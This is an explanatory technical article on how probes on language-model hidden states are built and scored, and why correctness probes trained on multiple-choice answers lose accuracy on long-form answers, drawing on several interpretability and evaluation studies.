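# Why probes trained on multiple-choice answers transfer poorly to long-form generation

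## What a probe reads and how a model writes

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, whether a statement is true, or whether the model's answer to a question is correct. Multiple-choice questions make convenient training data because each one comes with a short list of options and an answer key. But people usually ask language models for longer answers, and probes that do well on short answers often do much worse on free text of a sentence or more, which researchers call long-form generation. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), for example, one probe's average score on three long-form datasets was about half its average on three short-form ones, even when its training data matched the test data. The difference is partly due to what probes measure and partly due to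 how language models produce text.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector at each position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in this form:

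new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step works on each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states. Because attention runs only backwards through the text, only the last position has access to the entire input, which makes it a natural place for a probe to read.

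After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token. Under sampling, the rule draws at random according to those probabilities; under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. The new token joins the input, and the model runs again. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the probability of a whole text is then a product of one factor per token:

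P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

### Linear probes and directions

Most of the probes at issue here are linear. Given a hidden state h, a linear probe computes

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where y = 1 means that the property is present, w is a vector of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and leaves the language model itself frozen.

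The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states: moving h along w raises the probe's output. A cheaper way to get a direction is to average the hidden states of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the difference-of-means direction. Kulumba and colleagues compute a version of it for language by averaging French-minus-English differences over paired sentences. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit w, can give a different direction because it can use any combination of numbers that separates the training examples, while the difference of means depends only on how far apart the centres of the two groups are.

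When an answer has many tokens, researchers also have to choose which hidden states to give the probe. The probe can score each token separately, read only the last token's hidden state, or read an average of all the hidden states. Combining many tokens into one score or vector is called pooling. The research group EleutherAI compared last-token and averaged probes on two collections of datasets, and each method did better on one of them. The choice hardly matters for a multiple-choice prompt, but it does matter for an answer of several hundred tokens, and no default works everywhere.

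### What a score means

Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the formula above, with one probe per task and layer, to predict whether copying a hidden state from a reasoning run into a run without reasoning will recover the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of the states do so on average, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be 83% accurate without identifying any of those states.

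Researchers therefore tend to report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing gives 0.5, as does the classifier that always answers "no".

A probe with a high AUROC may have learned the task itself rather than read information already in the model's representations. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising them. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control,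 while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could memorise much more. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and control accuracy its selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but keeps one label in a control task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the field, notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to sentences. This makes them hard to apply to correctness, which is a property of whole answers.

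A comparison with the text alone is more useful for that purpose. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full input. Garg applied this to well-known probes for the truth of short statements. On two datasets of number comparisons, counts of letter and word sequences predicted the truth label with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there showed very little. But with number comparisons as training data and Spanish–English translations as test data, the text features fell to chance, while the published probes still reached 0.97. The floor rises again in free text because the baseline can use the written answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in ordinary generation, a baseline with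 ten features of the visible answer matches or beats probes on hidden states.

### Decodable and causally used

If a probe passes all these checks, the property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the hidden states. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information. As Belinkov points out, the probe and the model are trained in separate steps, and the probe's score doesn't measure what the model goes on to do.

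Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the information a probe reads, and the results so far are mixed. In a 2018 experiment described by Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's hidden states and found that the model then handled subject–verb agreement better. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states and found that removing a property could have little effect on the model's predictions even when the property was easy to decode.

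Activation patching is a common intervention of this type. Kulumba and colleagues describe it as three runs of the model: one on a normal input, one on a corrupted input, and one on the corrupted input with a single internal value copied from the normal run. If the output moves back towards normal, the copied value had a causal effect. Steering vectors are a less precise tool. The experimenter adds a direction to the hidden states while the model generates text and checks whether the text changes.

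Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports a signal that a probe could read but that did not improve generation when fed back into the model. The probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning on a logic task, before any answer appeared, to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Steering along directions from probes did not improve the answers, and neither did several other ways of using the signal during generation. Kirin tested one family of small models and does not rule out that some other method would work.

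### The gap between one state and a chain of draws

A multiple-choice probe maps one hidden state to one of a few labels. The prompt is complete, the hidden state at its last token does not change, and the answer key exists before the probe reads anything. (Such a probe may pick up the model's choice of a letter instead of knowledge of the answer, which is a separate difficulty.)

A long answer has a different structure. Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens, beginning with the prompt. After the prompt, each token is a draw

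xₜ ~ p(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and every draw changes the input from which the model computes the next hidden state. The property of interest, Y, equals 1 if the finished text is correct (or honest, or harmless) and 0 if it is not. Y belongs to the whole text, and at step t much of that text does not exist yet. The best possible forecast at that moment is

qₜ = P(Y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ)

The hidden states at step t depend only on x₁, …, xₜ, so no probe can forecast better than qₜ, which is Garg's ceiling applied to an unfinished text.

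Researchers can estimate qₜ directly. They stop the model at token t, let it finish the text many times, and count how often the result is correct. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this quantity the potential of a partial text and use 128 continuations for each estimate. Averaged over all the tokens the model might draw next, the forecast stays where it is:

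qₜ = Σ p(x | x₁, …, xₜ) · P(Y = 1 | x₁, …, xₜ, x)

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. Individual draws can move it a long way, though. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for single tokens that cause a sharp drop. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B had to factorise 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged. Most continuations before that token led to a correct answer, and most continuations after it did not. Across such failures on one set of grade-school problems, restarting the same model just before the damaging token gave a correct answer 60% of the time, against 23% just after it. The damage is sometimes reversible. In a trace by a different model, Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34, later fell from 0.44 to 0.16, and then climbed to 0.80 once the model had written "But wait" and begun to correct its arithmetic.

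How often this happens depends on the task. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) ran a similar analysis on GPT-3.5, with 30 questions for each of seven tasks. They found abrupt shifts in the likely final answer for 63% of the questions in a letter-manipulation task, 43% in a general-knowledge test, and none in a coin-flip puzzle. In one answer to a question about an actress, the correct name was the most likely final answer until the model wrote a different name in its first reasoning step, and after that the wrong name was almost certain.

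A probe can thus fail on long text for two reasons. The forecast may be impossible because the tokens that decide the outcome are still to come. Training cannot fix this, because it cannot raise qₜ. Or the information may be present in a form that the probe's weights do not fit, because hidden states in the middle of a paragraph differ from those at the end of a multiple-choice prompt. More varied training data could help with this second problem.

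A small example shows how low the upper limit on a probe's performance can be. Suppose that, under sampling, a model answers three equally common prompts correctly with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and that a probe reading the last token of each prompt outputs exactly these probabilities.

| Prompt | Chance of a correct answer | Best guess | How often the guess is right | Share of all correct answers | Share of all wrong answers |
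|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | correct | 0.9 | 60% | 7% |
| B | 0.5 | either | 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| C | 0.1 | wrong | 0.9 | 7% | 60% |

The probe's accuracy is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.77. Its AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The correct answer comes from a prompt with a higher score in 76% of such pairs and from the same prompt in 19%, so the AUROC is about 0.86. No probe that reads only the prompt can do better, so a measured AUROC of 0.80 on these prompts would be close to the best possible for such a probe.

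The same probe gives two answers to the same prompt the same score, so it can't tell them apart. Doing so requires reading tokens the model has already written. Kirin compared such answers using the 48-token probe, which scored the correct answer above the incorrect one 74% of the time, although on only 73 pairs.

Greedy decoding removes the limit because it involves no random draws. The prompt determines the text, so every qₜ is either 0 or 1 and a perfect forecast exists from the start. A linear probe may still be unable to find that forecast, since working out the outcome may take as much computation as generating the answer. Greedy decoding also doesn't prevent bad tokens. Depending on the model, 38% to 82% of the damaging tokens that Ko and colleagues identified were the model's most probable choice.

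### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of probes often run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

To test whether a probe trained on multiple-choice answers transfers to longer text, researchers apply its weights, unchanged, to hidden states from longer answers and compare its score with what can be predicted from the visible text. A good result would show that the same direction tracks the property in both settings, but not whether the model uses that direction.

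Another kind of evidence comes from steering free text, where the experimenter adds the direction to the hidden states during generation and measures the property in the finished answer. Changing which letter a model picks is weaker evidence, because a letter is a single token and an essay is hundreds of tokens sampled in sequence. The timing of steering may also matter, since Zur, Geiger and colleagues found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025) that steering works more easily at tokens where the model is uncertain how its reasoning will end.

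A probe can predict what a model will do even if the model has not planned it. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that hidden states predict later behaviour, such as declining to answer or breaking a required format, before the model produces any tokens. But a hard question makes a wrong answer likely, so a probe that detects hard questions will predict wrong answers without detecting a plan. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin found that token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did.

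*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes between information about a possible future, the computation that constructs it, and the causal influence of the represented future on what the model does. A probe tests only for the information. To get evidence of a plan, an experimenter would have to change the represented future and observe the model writing towards the new one. A failed probe does little to show that the information is absent, since, as Sion notes, the result applies only to that probe and the cases tested.

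## What a probe on a multiple-choice answer measures

Researchers train correctness probes on multiple-choice questions in two ways. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and asks the model to answer with a letter, and the probe reads the hidden state just before the model writes that letter. In the single-candidate format, the experimenter adds one possible answer to the question and runs the model over the combined text, and the probe reads the hidden state at the last token. Both formats supply the possible answers, so neither tests whether the model can come up with one itself, which long-form generation requires.

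### From four options to one letter

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested models on a deliberately easy task. A typical prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. Every model could write the colour without error, but some could not reliably give its letter. These models lacked symbol binding, the ability to connect the chosen answer to the symbol that stands for it. Olmo 7B acquired this ability quite suddenly, going from near chance to near 100% accuracy on the colour task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, although it still did poorly on harder question sets.

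Difficulty binding answers to letters can also hide what a model has learned. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The 7B model scored 26%, about chance, when it had to give a letter, and 32% when it was scored on the probabilities it assigned to the options' texts. The 70B model scored 68% with letters and 65% with texts.

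According to the most detailed account as of January 2026, a model answering a multiple-choice question first selects an option by its content, then converts that option into a letter. The evidence comes from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on easy science questions and a colour-copying task. At the line break after each option, a linear probe can detect whether that option is correct. Once the model has processed the last option, a probe with one output per position can identify the selected option's place in the list. The letter can be decoded only later, close to the point where the model writes it.

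Normally the second option is labeled B, so a probe for an option's position is also a probe for its letter. The experimenters therefore shuffled the letters into orders such as C, A, D, B. The hidden states then tracked the winning option's position just after the last option, and its letter near the answer.

To test which of these signals affects the output, the experimenters used activation patching. They copied the part of the hidden state that the four-way probe reads from a run with one answer into a run with another. Copying it just after the last option, or at the word "Answer", hardly changed the model's preference among the letters. Copying it at the opening bracket directly before the letter moved that preference fully towards the other answer. The probe can therefore decode the winning option well before the answer, but what it reads there doesn't control the letter.

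The correctness signal at each line break also depends on the letters. The probe reduces the hidden state there to a single number, which the experimenters copied between two prompts that had the same options under different letters. Matching the options by letter restored 87% of the original preference in Llama 3.2 3B and 45% in Qwen3 8B, while matching them by wording restored almost nothing in either model. A probe that appears to detect correct answers at this position may therefore be partly detecting a signal that helps route the answer to its letter.

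A model's attention step consists of many parallel units called heads, each with its own weighting of the earlier tokens. In earlier work on Chinchilla 70B, Lieberum and colleagues found heads that, at the last token, give most weight to the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's score. These heads use both whether a token is an option label and its position in the list. Another head, in layer 24 of 80, brings information from the text of the correct option to the last token. When the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this explanation held only partly.

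Select-and-copy heads, which researchers have studied since 2024, attend to the line break after the selected option instead of to its letter, and changing the letters doesn't affect them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most reliable ones are in layers 12 to 21 of 32. Setting the output of all such heads to zero lowers the model's accuracy to near chance, so the model relies on them.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested which layers determine the answer letter in an instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, which also has 32 layers. They swapped the last token's hidden state between prompts that had the correct answer in different positions. From layer 24 onwards, the swap changed the letter the model chose, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for the effect. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model at first gave probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and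 switched to the right labels only at layer 29. A test that changed the labels from A–D to 1–4 without moving the correct answer also pointed to layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the correct answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

| Step | Where it appears | Counterpart when the prompt shows no options |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate each option | Line break after the option; heads in layers 12–21 of 32 draw on it (Llama 3.1 8B) | Possible only for text already written |
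| Select one option | Line break after the last option; at the last token, layer 24 of 32 (Olmo 7B) | None, because there is no list |
| Bind it to a letter | Last few tokens before the answer; layer 29 of 32 for unusual labels (Olmo 7B) | None |
| Emit the letter | Last token, final layers | A choice of token, repeated until the answer is complete |

Two of the four steps don't occur in free text, and the other two change. A probe that relies on the position or letter of the winning option has no such signal to detect when the model writes a paragraph.

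Even in the multiple-choice format, a probe can find the model's choice more easily than it can find whether that choice is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains this difference using another decision, whether to refuse a question or make up an answer. The hidden states must encode that decision because they produce it, but the model need not represent correctness, which is a relation between the answer and the world. The same reasoning applies to choosing a letter. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that reads only the chosen letter will give the correct letter 90% of the time. Testing whether the probe has found anything more therefore requires questions that the model gets wrong.

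The measurements in that work fit this explanation. Across all questions, a hidden-state probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best predictor based on prompt features, such as the question's category. The probe did 3.0 points better on one subset and 2.5 points worse on another. All three differences were within the variation between test runs.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

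Single-candidate probes avoid the problem of letters, and they have produced the strongest evidence that hidden states contain answers the model fails to give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, begin by defining knowledge as an ability to rank answers. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, and then use some score S, computed from the model, to compare the two answers in each pair:

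K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher S) / (all pairs)

By this measure, a model has perfect knowledge of a fact when K = 1. K is like an AUROC computed within a single question, so a probe can't raise K just by detecting which questions are hard.

The score S is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

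To test this, Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, all answerable in a few words. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. The people and companies in the probe's training data did not appear in the test questions, so it could not have learned the tested facts from its labels.

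The paper compares the probe with three external scores. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for length. The third, P(True), is the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether a given answer is correct.

One example, from Gemma 2 9B, is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

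| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. But it scores both correct answers below 0.5, so if it were used as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual threshold, it would label both incorrect. K doesn't reflect this error because it measures only the order of the scores.

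Across the three main models, the probe's average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3 32B, which used 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. It asks the model to check an answer, which can bring out knowledge that the model doesn't show when asked to write one.

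The size of the gap depends on how good the external scores are. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound, because a better internal score might find more knowledge. But a better prompt might also bring more of that knowledge into the output and narrow the gap. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the three external scores used none. All three also score one answer at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would choose correctly between two answers shown side by side as A and B.

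For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. After the researchers added the missing reference answers, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one in 9% of all questions, although the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of all questions, the probe did this even though no sampled answer was correct in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

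Recognition has limits too, as became clear when the researchers used the probe to pick one of the 1,000 answers. The figures are averages over the three main models:

| How the final answer is chosen | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Probe's top choice among the samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's top choice, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

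Adding the reference answer raised the probe's result by 8.3 points, which shows how much the result suffers when the model fails to produce that answer. For another 20.6% of the questions, the samples already contained a correct answer, but the probe scored a wrong one higher. This can happen even when the average K is high, because a single wrong answer with a higher score displaces the right one. Some of those correct samples may also have been lucky guesses.

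### How the baseline decides whether hidden states "know more"

Any claim that hidden states contain more than the output depends on how the experimenter measures the output. In an extreme example from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises and reply YES or NO. It replied YES to all 1,200 problems, half of which had invalid conclusions, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

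Much of this information was available without a probe, in the model's logits. The YES logit minus the NO logit had an AUROC of 0.887, but it was positive for every problem, so choosing the answer with the higher logit always gave YES. Subtracting a single constant from this difference, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8B model of the same family, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and the logit difference had one of 0.980, so the probe added little.

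The probe keeps an advantage on some tasks. In a second test, the model had to say whether a series of moves on a grid ended at a given point. Every wrong endpoint was the correct endpoint of some other path, so the endpoint alone gave no clue. On short paths, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.59 for the difference in scores. A constant shift also cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. (Park, Pyun and Jo try to close such gaps inside the model with an intervention called KAPPA, which is a form of steering.)

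The main decision with multiple-choice questions is whether to use a lettered baseline or cloze scoring. In cloze scoring, the model is given the question without letters, and its answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability, usually after an adjustment for length. The result is sensitive to wording, so a correct option with unusual phrasing can score lower than a wrong one that reads more naturally.

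Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, show how much this matters. They take 50 questions, join each one to its correct answer and to each of its wrong answers, and read the last token's hidden state about two-thirds of the way through the model. After scaling every hidden state to length 1, they compute

d = average over questions of [h(question, correct answer) − mean h(question, wrong answer)]

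The vector d is a difference of means taken within each question. The probe's answer to a new question is the option whose hidden state has the largest dot product with d.

Subtracting the wrong answers is essential. Subtracting the hidden state for an empty answer instead produced a direction that was more consistent across questions but much less useful. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, it gave Gemma 2 2B an accuracy of 27.6%, compared with 66.5% for d. The direction from empty answers mainly reflects the fact that some answer is present.

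The work exists in two versions, with different titles and opposite main conclusions. *Correctness Is a Direction* covers five models and uses cloze scoring as its baseline. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, using the direction to choose answers gave 80% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, against 48% for cloze scoring. This version concludes that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output uses.

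The other version's abstract, dated October 2026, covers 12 models and adds the lettered format. The direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but fell below the best lettered output in all 36. These results suggest that the direction recovers information that cloze scoring loses, but that most of the apparent hidden knowledge disappears once the model can answer with a letter.

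Cloze scoring is a fair baseline for testing whether the direction d is a better scoring rule, because both score each option separately, whereas a lettered prompt lets the model compare all the options before it answers. To support the stronger claim that the model cannot express what its hidden states contain, d has to outperform the best output available. The best output depends on the model, and for Chinchilla 7B, which could barely use letters, it would have been cloze scoring.

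TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, is a different kind of exception, because a direction can do well on it without checking whether an answer fits the question. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, a direction from 50 TruthfulQA questions seemed to do especially well, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 28.7% with cloze scoring to 80.4%. But according to the October abstract, a direction computed from the answers alone keeps 0.96 of the accuracy.

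The likely explanation is that true and false answers in TruthfulQA differ in style. Confident answers are often the false ones, so a direction that separates cautious from confident wording would score well. Cloze scoring would score poorly because the familiar misconception is often the more probable text. A high score may therefore show that the direction detects a style of writing. Such a direction would be of little use in long answers, where true and false statements can have the same tone.

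Some internal signals are more accurate than the letter the model outputs. Experimenters can read an answer from a select-and-copy head by finding the option to which the head responds most strongly. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text, this raised accuracy from 33.5% to 60.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 69.5% to 85.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. It did not help Llama 3 70B, whose output scored 82.5% and whose head scored 82.1%. On MMLU, the gain for Llama 3.1 8B was only about three points.

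Part of these gains probably comes from correcting errors that occur when the model converts its selected option into a letter. If so, the head picks out the correct option, but the later layers don't produce its letter. Free text involves no such conversion, so correcting for it wouldn't improve a probe there. The head also depends on the line breaks between listed options, which free text doesn't have.

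*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to an error detector that already used information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On the detector's other task, finding identifiers that did not exist in a knowledge base, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, but its score was already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement.

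*Revealing economic facts* (2025) makes a stronger case for hidden states. A linear model trained on them with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answer did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The method also worked for statistics that had no labelled examples, so the labels cannot explain the whole advantage. However, the baseline was the number the language model wrote, and also using the probabilities it gave to other numbers might have closed some of the gap.

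### Using the direction on answers the model writes

All of these comparisons give the probe a finished answer to score. The natural next test is to have the model write several answers and use the direction to choose among them. Armstrong and colleagues report such a test in the version of *Correctness Is a Direction* that includes the cloze baseline. For each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without options, the model wrote five answers, one by greedy decoding and four by sampling. They then used the direction from ARC-Challenge to pick one.

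Using the direction to choose among the five answers gave a correct answer for 35.3% of the questions. Always taking the greedy answer gave 36.0%, and picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. The direction didn't improve accuracy on answers the model had written itself, although it had raised accuracy by up to 32 points on listed options.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in answer format. The direction came from short answers such as "Photosynthesis", but the model's own answers varied in length and could be whole sentences that continued after naming the answer. The last token of such a sentence may belong to a date or a side remark, and its hidden state can differ greatly from that of a one-word answer's last token. They suggest computing the direction from answers in the same format as the generated ones, but did not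 test this.

The test changed more than the format. Question writers supplied the wrong options in ARC-Challenge, while the model generated the wrong answers in TriviaQA and so had given each of them enough probability to write it. The model's own wrong answers may be harder to tell from correct ones. The subject also changed from school science to general knowledge, and the direction for "correct" can differ between tasks. The test cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of format.

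The reranking results of Gekhman and colleagues offer a rough comparison. They trained their probe on answers that the model had written to the same four types of question as in the test. Even with this matched data and answers of only a few words, the probe added 2.5 points to greedy decoding, about a tenth of the 23.1 points that a perfect choice among the samples would have added. In the TriviaQA test, a perfect choice would have added 10.7 points, but reranking with the direction lost 0.7. The two experiments differ in their models, questions and number of samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the matched training data.

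## How much accuracy is lost when the answers get longer

Two studies from 2026 examine the effect of answer length more systematically than the TriviaQA test did. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* compares probes of the same design on answers of one to three words and on answers of a sentence or two. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, train probes on short benchmark answers and test them on individual claims from texts of up to 512 tokens.

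Neither study reports how a probe trained only on multiple-choice questions performs on long text. Both mix multiple-choice data with other short-answer data, so their results mostly concern short-answer training in general.

### Five kinds of training data

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* introduces ProbeDrift, a test suite with six test datasets. SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and CoQA (questions about a passage) have short answers, with averages of 1.5 to 2.5 words. The other three count as long-form. XSum and CNN/DailyMail contain news summaries averaging 21 and 54 words, and PubMedQA contains biomedical questions whose answers average 37 words. The long-form sets average 37.5 words overall, which is much shorter than most people would expect from the term.

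For each test dataset, the researchers trained probes on 1,800 examples from five different sources:

| Setting | Training data when the test is question answering | Training data when the test is summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | The test dataset's own training examples | The same |
| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets | The same |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD (medical questions) | SAMSum (summaries of chats) |
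| Several datasets, other task | 600 examples from each of three summarisation sets | 300 examples from each of six question sets |
| One dataset, other task | SAMSum | MedQUAD |

The number of examples is fixed, so a lower score cannot come from a smaller training set. But the paper acknowledges that a new task usually changes the domain, difficulty and answer length all at once.

ProbeDrift scores each probe by its prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. Suppose a user discards a model's answers one at a time, starting with the one the probe trusts least. With a good probe, the average quality of the remaining answers rises quickly. Plotting this average against the share of answers discarded gives a curve, and the PRR compares the area A under that curve with two others:

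PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Here A_random comes from discarding answers at random, and A_perfect comes from always discarding the worst remaining answer. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random ranking scores 0, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0.

If a probe discards two right and two wrong answers in the order wrong, right, wrong, right, the share of right answers among those remaining is 1/2 at the start, then 2/3, 1/2 and 1, for an average of 0.667. A perfect ranking would average 0.792 and a random one 0.5, so the PRR is (0.667 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75. The two scales are easy to confuse, but a PRR of 0.5 is a respectable score, while an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

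### One probe on short and long answers

The most robust probe in the comparison, SAPLMA, was also one of the simplest. Azaria and Mitchell proposed it in 2023. It is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. In ProbeDrift, its input is the average hidden state of the answer's tokens, and the version below takes that average from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | PRR, short answers | PRR, long answers |
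|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

Even with matched training data, the probe scores half as high on long answers as on short ones. With other training data, it keeps only 9% to 38% of its matched score on long answers, compared with 41% to 73% on short ones. The pattern is the same for Gemma 2 9B, where the probe scores 0.32 on long answers with matched training data and between −0.05 and 0.10 with other data.

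The order of the four transfer scores on long answers means little because they come from a single training run. When the researchers repeated some of the training with five random seeds, the three-dataset averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 under transfer. More training data did not reliably help. Doubling the training set lowered the score for training on another task from 0.30 to 0.17, and quadrupling it brought the score back to 0.32.

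The effect of length is also hard to separate from the effect of task, because two of the three long-form datasets are summarisation. The third, PubMedQA, is question answering, so it can be compared with TriviaQA. With matched training, the probe scored 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.39 on PubMedQA. Under transfer, it scored 0.33 to 0.48 on TriviaQA and 0.04 to 0.19 on PubMedQA. The drop therefore occurs in question answering as well as summarisation, although biomedical questions differ from trivia in many ways besides answer length.

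The last row of the table is a baseline that uses no probe and ranks answers by the probability the model gave to the whole sequence of tokens. On short answers, this baseline beats the SAPLMA probe in all four transfer settings. Only one method in the comparison beat it under transfer, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method also uses the sequence probability. On long answers, the baseline is no better than guessing.

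Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, explain why the answer-probability baseline fails on longer answers. When the answer is a single letter, its probability reflects the model's confidence in that option. A full-sentence answer can be worded in many ways, and the model splits its probability among them. As in cloze scoring, a correct answer gets a low probability if its wording is unusual or long. Adjusting for length doesn't solve this. When they removed the options from MMLU questions and had the models write out the answers, a length-adjusted score generally failed to predict correctness, even in stronger models.

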